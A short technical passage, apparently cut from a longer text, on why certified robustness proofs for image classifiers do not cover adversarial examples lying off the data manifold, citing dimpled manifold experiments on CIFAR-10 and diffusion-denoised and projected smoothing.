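An ordinary adversarial example usually falls outside the last three regions. In the dimpled manifold experiments, about 97% of the squared length of CIFAR-10 attacks was perpendicular to the autoencoder's surface. A proof about a similar model's outputs does not apply to such an image, even if the model has learned the manifold perfectly. Diffusion-denoised smoothing and projected smoothing cover the image if it is close enough to the original, but neither proof assumes that the data lie on a manifold.
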